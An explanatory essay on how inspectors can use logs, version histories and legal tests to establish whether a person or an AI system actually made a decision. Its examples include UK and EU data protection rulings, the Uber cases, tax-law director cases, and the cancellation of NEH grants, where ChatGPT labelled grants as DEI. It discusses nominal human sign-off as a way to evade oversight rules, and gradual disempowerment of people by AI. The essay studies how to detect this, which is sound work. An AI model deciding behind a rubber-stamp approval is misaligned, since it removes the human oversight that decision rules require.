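# How internal records show whether a person or an AI made a decision

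## Why a signature does not show who decided

Organisations use AI systems to recommend whom to interview, which claims to pay and which grants to end. Usually a person, the *approver*, then makes the outcome official with a name, a click or a signature. The approver may have weighed the case and agreed with the AI, or may have given a *nominal sign-off*, which means approving whatever the AI produced without weighing the case. An *inspector* is anyone who reads an organisation's records to find out whether a person or an AI system decided. The inspector has to work out whether the approver weighed the case, using only the records the organisation kept.

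In an invented case, a tenant asks a city council for a hardship grant. The *decision record* (everything the council keeps about this decision) contains the tenant's application, bank statements and a doctor's letter. It also contains an AI system's recommendation to refuse, reasons drafted by the AI, and a last line with a manager's name, the word "approved" and the time. Nothing in this record shows whether the manager made the decision. The software adds her name whenever she clicks, and the AI wrote the reasons. The outcome matches the AI's recommendation, but it would also match if she had checked every page and agreed. She might have spent twenty minutes on the bank statements and found savings that the tenant had left out, or she might have approved forty refusals in a row before a meeting, and the last line would be the same either way.

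Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the second history "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally part of the process but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They argue that a recorded review may then be little evidence that the organisation could have caught or stopped a mistake. They also warn against assuming that oversight is fictional because people approve most outputs unchanged, since the AI may simply be good at the task. Their perspective piece does not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

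### Who needs the answer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, mainly because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice letting the tools decide. UK law uses the title phrase for human review that can and does influence the outcome. Employers have a stake in claiming such review because decisions made without it are subject to extra legal safeguards.

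A manager's click is little evidence of whether she or a tool made the decision. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can see every score and every answer. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The same manager may have weighed a green candidate's answers carefully, but her click looks the same in both cases.

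When somebody challenges a decision in court, it can matter who made it. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled on the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants. It mattered in that case who had actually chosen which grants to terminate.

The remaining users are hypothetical. They are the parties to an agreement that would keep certain decisions with people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for wanting one. It argues that people steer economies and states partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do that work better and more cheaply, people's unintended influence fades and their intended influence weakens with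 it. This can happen without any AI seizing power. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that cedes decisions to AI, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Eventually politicians may only "ostensibly" make decisions, with AI systems advising them and writing the text. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, though they expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and other countries may overtake one that holds back alone, so they think success depends on international coordination. This is a forecast from incentives, and not everyone accepts it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. But the point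 about evasion does not depend on the whole forecast, since a party could evade such a rule with little effort by having a person approve decisions without exercising any judgement.

No such binding agreement with a way to check compliance exists yet. The closest thing is an oral understanding about military operations. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). The two governments have not yet settled which operations count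 as major or how much human involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Earlier steps went no further. The United States and China affirmed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has an enforcement or verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where any single country can block a deal, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N.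 talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Bessent's wording, "a human being involved", would not help an inspector much, because read literally it describes the council manager at 14:07 whichever of the two histories is true.

### Recommending, writing and deciding

An inspector has to distinguish between recommending an outcome, writing the reasons for it and deciding it, which records tend to merge. Recommending means proposing an outcome. Writing the reasons means composing the text that justifies the outcome to the applicant, a superior or a court. Deciding means settling which outcome takes effect while another is still possible. In the hardship file, the AI recommended the outcome and wrote the reasons, but it is unclear whether it also decided. A single "approve" button merges all three acts because one click adopts the outcome and the text and puts a name under both.

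Part of this separation can be built into the software. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that an AI system should only propose actions and that permission to act should come from outside it, with independent approval as well for high-risk actions. This is a sound safety measure, but it guarantees only that something other than the model gives permission. If a person gives it, she may still not have weighed the decision, which is presumably why they also call for tests of whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

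The ICO rejects the argument that people made the decision earlier, when they set the system up. Hiring managers and psychologists do help to choose what a recruitment tool rewards, and one could call every score an application of their judgement. But they do this work long before anybody applies, so it cannot alter the outcome for a particular person.

Deciding and writing can come apart in either direction, which gives four combinations.

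| Who decided | Who wrote the reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A recruiter goes through every candidate's score, answers and CV, makes a choice, and types a note explaining it |
| Person | AI | The council manager reads the bank statements, decides to refuse, and has the AI draft the letter |
| AI | Person | A hiring manager glances at a red score, rejects the candidate, and types "too little customer experience" |
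| AI | AI | The council manager approves the recommendation and the drafted reasons in one click, with the application unopened |

The two recruiters come from the ICO's examples, which concern only who decided; the typed notes are an invention to complete the set.

As the second row shows, an inspector who establishes that an AI wrote the refusal letter has not established who decided to refuse. The manager may have made the decision first and then had the AI write the letter, much as she might once have dictated it to a secretary.

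The third row is harder to catch because the file contains a reason in a person's own words, which makes it look better. People can write a justification for an outcome they did not choose, and may well believe it. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose that high-stakes systems require the operator to fill in a justification field in her own words. This may make some approvers stop and think, but when an approver does not, the AI still makes the decision and the requirement only moves the file from the fourth row to the third.

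Some decisions have no signature to examine. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models a hiring process in which an AI ranks the applicants and applies a cut-off, a meeting draws up a shortlist, and a hiring manager makes the final choice. People exercise real judgement at the later stages, but only over candidates above the cut-off. The AI alone excludes everyone else, and no human ever sees them. If asked who made the hiring decisions, the firm could truthfully name its manager and produce her notes on every finalist, but that answer would be wrong for most applicants if the cut-off was high. Automated rejection is not unusual. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals, by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. An inspector therefore has to ask who decided each outcome for each person, and the sample of files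 has to include people who were rejected early.

### What an inspector can look at

If the signature is the same whether a person or an AI made the decision, the evidence has to come from things that differ between the two cases. These are, broadly, what the approver did, what the text looks like, and how outcomes change when the AI's advice changes.

Evidence of the approver's conduct comes mostly from records that software creates automatically. An *audit log* lists who opened, changed or approved what, and gives each event a *time stamp*, the date and time the computer recorded, often to the second. A *version history* keeps the saved states of a document, normally with the author and time of each, so an inspector can compare the AI's draft with the final letter and find every word that somebody changed.

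Suppose the log for the hardship case shows that the manager opened the case page at 14:06:48 and approved at 14:07:01, with no other entry. Thirteen seconds is not enough time to read four pages and three bank statements, and the log has no record of her opening them. Now suppose the log shows instead that she opened the application at 13:44 and the doctor's letter at 13:52, and the version history shows that she deleted a sentence from the AI's draft at 14:03. This second record is much closer to what a person leaves when she makes a decision, though it does not prove that she weighed the case, since she may have opened the documents without reading them. Time stamps also show the order of events. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives most weight to oversight while a person can still intervene before the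 output takes effect. An approval time-stamped later than the refusal letter comes too late for that, however long it took.

An inspector can also check whether the reasons in the text repeat those in other files word for word, whether the text shows signs of AI writing, and whether it mentions anything specific to this applicant. Most of this is evidence of who wrote the text, and only indirectly of who decided, as the four combinations show. An exception is when the decision in the final letter depends on a fact from the doctor's letter that appears nowhere in the AI's output, because a person probably found that fact.

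The way outcomes respond to advice is the evidence closest to the definition of a nominal sign-off, because it shows what happens when the AI recommends something else. Suppose the council installs a new version of its AI on a Monday, and recommended refusals rise from 20% to 35% of applications. The managers' own refusals rise by the same amount that week, although the applicants are no different. The AI's advice was probably determining the outcomes, though the managers might all have found the new advice more convincing. An organisation can also test this deliberately by mixing *planted errors*, which are intentionally wrong recommendations, with the real ones and checking whether approvers catch them. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the detection rate for such errors as one indicator of fictional oversight, along with average review time and the rates at which reviewers override the AI or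 pass a case upwards. These results describe an approver or an office over many cases, but the tenant wants to know about a single case.

What an inspector can learn about how a decision was made depends on what the organisation kept, and a bare log of approvals holds little. *Brain API* (2026) compares two kinds of record in a related field, software that automatically admits or rejects requests from other software. Of six questions about each decision, an average of two could be answered from an ordinary log, and all six from a fuller record that also covered the alternatives and the basis for the choice. The fuller record was the paper's own design and no human approver was involved, so the scores matter less than the kinds of question that the log could not answer, such as what the alternatives were and whether anyone could re-derive the choice.

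Records of human decisions may also omit what the person saw. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on a European Commission platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI. It argues that many organisations could show six months later that the override happened, but far fewer could show what was on the clinician's screen, how confident the AI's recommendation was, or which version of the model produced it. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, an opinion piece, adds that an approval should stay attached to whatever the organisation eventually uses. If someone regenerates a letter after a manager approves it, her name is on a text she never saw, and only a version history would show the change.

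*Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the control of frontier AI, proposes a record that exists before anyone acts on a decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The entry for challenges is the useful one here, because a name under "who decided" shows no more than a signature does.

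A sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), from a demonstration about faulty equipment, comes closer to what an inspector would hope to find. The system initially scores a broken sensor at 0.91 and a broken linkage at 0.84. The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor because the cited document excludes this serial number, then adds evidence that replacing the sensor had not cured the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, the linkage's stays the same, and the reviewer authorises "linkage". An AI could have written the reviewer's short notes, so their wording proves little about who decided. The sequence is much harder to reconcile with a nominal sign-off, because the system's top-scoring diagnosis changed after the reviewer's two interventions.

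## Choosing the test for a human decision

Suppose the council manager in the hardship case had full authority to award the grant, knew the AI system well and had a free afternoon, but approved the refusal thirteen seconds after opening the case page. Whether she made the decision depends on what counts as making one. She did if it is enough either that a person took part or that she could have changed the result, but she almost certainly did not if she had to weigh this tenant's circumstances. More logs would not settle the question, because nobody disputes what she did.

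An inspector should choose a test and write it down before opening any files. If she chooses afterwards, she can pick the test that gives the answer she wants, and the organisation can fairly complain that it arranged its work to meet a different one.

### Four candidate tests

The easiest test to meet is *participation*, which requires only that a person took part before the outcome took effect. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European regulators interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, as requiring more than this. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On the most literal reading, one human click would take a decision outside Article 22, just as it would satisfy Bessent's phrase about a human being involved, and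 the manager who clicks through forty refusals before a meeting would have made forty human decisions. The guidelines rule this reading out. Under the main passage, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatic profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

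*Capacity* requires more. The approver must have had the authority, competence, time and information to change the result. Regulators have worked out this test in the most detail, probably because an inspector can check much of it from job descriptions, training records, software permissions and staffing figures. One of the AEPD's examples is a prison officer who has to carry out a parole decision based partly on an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. He can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so his part in the process does not count. Another is a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a manager who sees at once that monitoring software has flagged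 the wrong employee. She has the formal authority to correct the mistake, but nobody has ever told her how to make changes in the system. The capacity test gives the wrong answer for the council manager with the free afternoon, because she had every opportunity to decide but didn't use it.

The *consideration* test requires that a person actually weighed the case. The ICO draws this line when it distinguishes someone who can really influence a decision from someone who applies a system's output without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate. American courts use a version of the test for lawyers who sign debt collection letters. The test is close to what most people mean by making a decision, but it has trouble with excessive deference. A manager might read every page, conclude that the tenant deserves the grant, and refuse it anyway because she trusts the AI more than herself.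 She would pass the test even though her consideration made no difference to the outcome. One could reply that deferring was her decision, as it is when a family doctor defers to a specialist, and that seems fair for a single case. But if she defers every time she and the AI disagree, the AI is determining all the outcomes.

The fourth test, *tracking*, comes from a philosophy paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons. The paper extends this to a whole system of people and machines, which must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use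 it. A second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. To apply tracking to a single decision, we hold the AI's recommendation fixed and vary the approver's reasons. For example, if the manager had concluded that the tenant's undeclared savings were really a loan from his sister, would the tenant have got the grant?

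This is the most direct test of whether a person made a difference, but it fails in two ways. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to explain how people can control a machine without supervising each of its actions, so a recruitment tool could pass if it reliably rejects the candidates its designers would have rejected, even if no person ever sees those candidates. The test can also miss a decision that a person made. Suppose the manager reads the file and refuses the grant for good reasons, unaware that her superior would have reversed any award. No change in her reasons could have changed the outcome, yet it would be odd to say that she decided nothing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases with this structure in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise.

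The four tests give different answers in quite ordinary situations.

| Situation | Participation | Capacity | Consideration | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager with authority, training and time approves without opening the file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A prison officer reads the whole parole report but can only carry out the result | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A manager reads each file, forms her own view, and always gives way to the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
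| A recruitment tool rejects a candidate as its designers would have wanted, and nobody looks | No | No | No | Yes |
| A manager reads the file and agrees with the AI, but would have overruled it if she had found a reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What data protection law requires

Regulators have mostly settled on a test that combines capacity with consideration. Courts have found this test hard to apply, as a dispute between Uber and drivers it had removed for alleged fraud shows. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only raised a signal, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The Court of Appeal disagreed in April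 2023, finding on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Requiring a second person to agree adds nothing if neither person weighs the case.

A later and much larger case against Uber needed only the participation test. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 over software that suspended or removed drivers between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company's policies include human reviews. If Uber can show that people did look at these cases, the courts will probably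 have to decide whether they looked hard enough. For now, the size of the fine doesn't show how a regulator would treat a nominal sign-off that looks careful.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way of shifting a decision to someone else in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and it had been told that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In such a case, an inspector who looks only at the bank's loan officer would miss the automated decision. But the court put no figure on "strongly". Lenders have good reason to rely on credit scores, and a loan officer may rely on one heavily while still checking whether the applicant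 has an explanation for a missed payment.

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026 according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The middle three criteria concern the person's capacity, but the first and last concern what the person did, so an employer cannot satisfy the guidance only by documenting the person's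 authority and training.

The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria every time. Occasional spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the person was involved. In an example that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This brief example takes the review as given, but an inspector would have to establish that it happened. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. Final guidance was due that summer and a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, so an inspector should check which version applies.

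### One hiring process, two kinds of decision

The ICO compared recruitment practice with this standard by speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. Their recruitment tools gave each candidate a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Employers cited managers' reviews of these scores as human involvement, but could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some of those candidates got only a nominal sign-off, and for others no manager intervened.

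In the ICO's red, amber and green example, the manager barely looked at the reds, although her training had taught her to review all of the scores. An inspector who read only the training material would have concluded that a person decided every case. Suppose 200 people apply, the tool marks 20 green, 40 amber and 140 red, and the manager's name is on every decision. If she weighs all the greens and half the ambers, she has decided 40 cases and the AI has decided the other 160.

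Who decides may therefore differ from candidate to candidate, even when one manager uses one tool on one afternoon. To save time, the inspector can group candidates whom the manager treated alike. The ICO expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about a candidate or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. It also notes that many suppliers neither designed nor marketed their tools to make decisions, so a contract that describes a product as "decision support" is weak evidence of how a customer uses it. The findings show that this failure occurs among real employers, but they don't include a rate that an inspector could apply elsewhere.

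The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants reviewers to be free to use relevant information that the algorithm lacks. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. The regulator also stresses that reviewers should actually overrule the algorithm when necessary, not just have permission to. It sets no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the context.

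The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, goes further in one respect by recommending a presumption of automation wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and observers worried that it had become the decision-maker in practice. This presumption makes sense as a precaution, since it is meant to get organisations to improve oversight. But frequent agreement with a tool isn't enough to establish that the tool made the decisions, because officers might also follow it frequently if they checked its ratings and found them sound.

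The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. That is a reasonable aim for a safeguard but a poor test of who decided. A manager who studies a file for an hour and overrules a correct recommendation has made the decision herself, even if she decided badly and left the tenant worse off.

### Company directors who sign what others prepared

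Courts were distinguishing real decisions from signatures long before AI became a concern. Under tax law in the UK and several other countries, where a company pays tax can depend on where people actually manage and control it. If a board in a low-tax country signs whatever an owner or adviser elsewhere has prepared, a court may have to decide whether the board made the decisions.

In *Wood v Holden* (2006), the Court of Appeal in England considered a Dutch company that a British couple's advisers had brought into a tax plan. The company's managing director, a Dutch bank's trust company, signed agreements that the advisers had drawn up. The tax authority argued that the real decisions were made in Britain, but the court held that the Dutch director had made them. It distinguished outsiders who advise or influence a board, even when everyone expects the board to follow their advice, from outsiders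 who take over its functions or dictate its decisions. On this view, it matters little that someone else thought of the transaction, wrote the documents and expected a signature.

*Laerstate BV v HMRC* (2009) shows the limit of that tolerance. The owner of a Dutch company settled its major share dealings himself, while a director in the Netherlands signed the documents. A UK tax tribunal found that the company's management was in Britain. It accepted that directors can follow an owner's wishes and still decide, provided they consider those wishes first. Directors who sign without thinking about what the documents are make no decision. To decide, a director needs at least the minimum information a person would need to choose whether to sign or refuse. The High Court of Australia took a similarly practical view in *Bywater Investments v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Several companies had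 directors abroad, but an accountant in Sydney made the decisions and the directors carried them out, so the court treated the companies as Australian residents.

The Laerstate minimum is useful to an inspector because it does not require wisdom, originality or even much work. The council manager does not have to think of the refusal or write the letter herself, but she must know enough about what she is approving to be able to say no. If she knows only that case 4,117 is waiting for a click, she has no basis for saying no.

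UK company law has a related test based on habits. A *shadow director* is someone who is not on the board but whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. The Companies Act 2006 excludes people who merely give professional advice. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that someone can be a shadow director even if the directors have not surrendered all their discretion. Software cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person, but the same reasoning applies to a board or an office that is accustomed to act on an AI's output. In both cases, a board that always follows good advice, such as a lawyer's, looks much like one that takes orders, which is presumably one reason the Act excludes professional advice. The inspector can use a habit of agreement to decide where to look, but she still has to find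 out the reason for it.

Requiring the person to have had any information at all is open to a serious objection. In *Wood v Holden*, Lord Justice Chadwick pointed out that ill-informed or ill-advised management decisions are still management decisions. People often decide on a hunch, a headline or a colleague's word, and nobody concludes that the colleague decided. If inspectors reclassified every careless approval as an AI decision, careless approvers could also blame the AI for choices that were theirs to make.

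The objection is a good reason to reject any test that requires a thorough or good decision, but not to reject the Laerstate minimum. A manager who skims the bank statements and misunderstands them has still made a decision, though an ill-informed one, whereas one who never learns what the application is about has not formed a view at all. The excuse is also less of a problem than it looks, because an organisation can hold an approver responsible for failing to decide when deciding was her job.

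The tax cases have limits as precedents. The other possible decision-maker was always human, and the courts were examining a few large transactions, signed by directors who had few other documents to deal with that day. No court has yet had to decide how little attention an approver with several hundred cases a week can give each one and still meet the minimum.

### Sorting, rule-making and framing

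All of this assumes that a case reaches an approver. Often an AI sorts the cases first, and a person sees only some of them. The ICO's reds are one example. Another is a 2023 case in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, described in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked for information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, and the court had to consider whether these involved decisions that significantly affected the drivers. In a newer collective claim, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. If a driver is never offered a ride, an inspector has no approval to examine.

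Search engines, spam filters and secretaries sort constantly, so a workable rule is to count sorting as a decision only when it ends someone's chance of an outcome that the test is meant to cover. Rejecting a job applicant meets that condition, but moving an application from Tuesday's pile to Wednesday's usually does not, unless the money runs out on Tuesday. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding to the reviewer's cases some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. This keeps the reviewer alert and gives an inspector something to compare, but it does not change who decided about the unselected people left out of that random sample.

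People can also decide in advance by setting a rule. The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards it accepts. When the system rejects a card, the business made that decision, because the system only applies a rule a person set. In the ICO's example of a lettings platform, by contrast, software assesses payment behaviour, landlords' ratings and other signals, and blocks some people from renting expensive properties. That system makes a judgement about each person, and the platform's designers did not decide each case merely by building it.

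The difference seems to be whether the rule leaves anything to judge. One way to check is to give a clerk the rule and the agreed facts and ask her to work out the result by hand. "Refuse anyone with more than £10,000 in savings" passes this test, but "Refuse anyone who is unlikely to be in real hardship" fails because two careful clerks could disagree. Even the first rule can hide an AI decision, though. If an AI reads the bank statements and works out whether the sister's £9,000 counts as savings, it settles the fact that determines the outcome. The inspector should ask who established the facts as well as who set the rule.

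Framing is the hardest of the three, because the approver may think carefully and still have had little to decide. Before the council installed its AI, the manager might have offered the tenant a smaller grant, a loan, or a month's delay while he found missing papers. If the screen now offers only "award" and "refuse", she may weigh the two conscientiously, but the software has ruled out everything else. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives such a binary choice as an example of how an algorithm can narrow a reviewer's options. The order of information also matters. People tend to be influenced by what they see first, so a reviewer who sees the words "potential fraudster" before the evidence may read the evidence differently.

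Yet framing alone cannot disqualify a decision. Civil servants choose which options to put before a minister, and if that made the decision theirs, ministers would hardly ever decide anything. The test is whether the approver could reject the set of options. A minister can usually send civil servants back for better ones, and may know enough to do so. If the manager can enter an outcome that the AI did not offer, and knows that she can, her choice between "award" and "refuse" is reasonably hers. If she cannot, it is more accurate to say that she chose between two outcomes, and that whoever or whatever set the options decided there would be only two.

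### A test for an agreement that limits delegation

Data protection law tests whether a decision was automated to determine which safeguards apply. A UK employer may let a tool decide if the employer applies those safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). If an agreement reserved certain decisions to people, a finding that a tool had made one of them would mean that a party had breached the agreement. The parties would therefore have more reason to game the test and contest the result.

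The most suitable test for that purpose seems to be whether a person considered the individual case before the outcome took effect. That person must have had the power to refuse the outcome (capacity) and enough information to be able to refuse it (the Laerstate minimum). Some of the evidence they considered must have come from a source other than the AI.

The last requirement is stricter than the standard in the company cases, and AI summaries make it necessary. Suppose the manager's screen shows "Refuse: undeclared savings of £9,000". She can read that in well under thirteen seconds, and it arguably gives her enough to say no. But she can disagree only on grounds that the AI's summary includes, and the screen doesn't show that the money was a loan. Opening the bank statements would meet the requirement. She need not read every page of a long file, since experienced officials rarely do.

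Participation is too easy to fake to be worth writing into an agreement. A capacity test alone would let a party hire well-trained officials, give them plenty of time and never check whether they used it. Capacity is a good first test, though, because the inspector can stop there if the approver had no power to refuse. Tracking is hard to apply to a single file, because the two sides would be arguing about what a manager would have done if she had thought differently. Over many files it becomes valuable evidence, since the inspector can see whether outcomes simply change with the AI's advice.

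Some parties will want a stricter test, because a manager who reads everything and always defers to the AI would pass the proposed one. If the agreement is meant to preserve people's influence over outcomes, as Kulveit and colleagues would want, she contributes nothing to that purpose. A stricter agreement could require approvers to record their own view before they see the AI's. The record would then show when the two really disagreed and whose view prevailed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a similar exercise, called *cognitive forcing*, in which a reviewer makes several decisions before the algorithm provides any input, so that someone can compare the two. Recording views first takes a good deal of time, and an approver could quietly ask another AI for her first opinion. It is probably worth doing for a small number of irreversible decisions, such as starting a military operation.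 For those, the parties might also refuse to count rules set in advance as human decisions, because under a standing order to attack when certain conditions are met, nobody is there to notice if the conditions came about by mistake.

One argument for a looser test is that an office handling thousands of small grants may not be able to have someone open the evidence in each one. Kulveit and colleagues' point about evasion also applies, since a party gains more by evading a rule the more burdensome it is. A strict test also exposes honest parties to false accusations, because an official who thought carefully and agreed with the AI may have left little trace of it. A looser test could require capacity for every case but careful review of only a random sample, which would take less work and be easier to prove. However, AI would in effect decide the cases outside the sample, which is why the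 ICO does not accept spot checks. If the parties accept that, they would do better to list the decisions that AI may make than to broaden the definition of a human decision to include them.

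## Tracing one decision through the file: the cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The notices carried the name of the agency's Acting Chairman, Michael McDonald. Scholarly associations and grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful, partly because Congress gave power over NEH's grants to its chairperson, but two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had chosen which grants to end. DOGE was a body in the President's office meant to cut spending. The judge established who had made the choices as an inspector would, from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

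It is unclear whether the government has appealed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records an appeal from August 2025, but the plaintiffs filed that appeal against an earlier order. A successful appeal could change the case's legal significance, but it would be less likely to change the account of how events unfolded, since neither side disputed most of it.

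One of the cancelled grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. The grant appears in the records at almost every stage of the decision.

### From a list of keywords to 1,400 notices

Early in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and some related subjects. NEH's own staff made the first list, which covered grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection with those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but didn't cancel any grants.

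The two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still to pay, which he presumed the government could claw back. The dates of these records matter because they show two people picking targets before ChatGPT had assessed the grants.

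The agency then sent over its staff's ratings. Fox turned to the grants marked "not applicable" because, he testified, he was looking for more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT classified the Colfax documentary as DEI because it explored an event that had significantly affected Black civil rights.

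The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has published documents it obtained through the lawsuit. Its list of them (ACLS, 2026) gives the number of descriptions Fox submitted as 1,162 and quotes another instruction from his prompt, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Two of the answers in the judgment use those phrases. Either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox ran more than one version of the prompt, and an inspector would need the full history of his account to find out which. The instruction would also have made the answers look less alike, so the finished text alone is weak evidence of how someone produced it.

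Fox combined the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers in new spreadsheets, with one column for whether a grant was DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale". He pasted ChatGPT's explanations into the second column word for word. According to ACLS, he also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged, so a "Yes" could come from a staff member's rating or from a one-line ChatGPT answer. McDonald received the lists, but nobody told him where the rationales had come from. An inspector with only the combined spreadsheets would not have known either. The earlier spreadsheet held ChatGPT's original answers, so an inspector who had it could match the text directly instead of guessing from its style.

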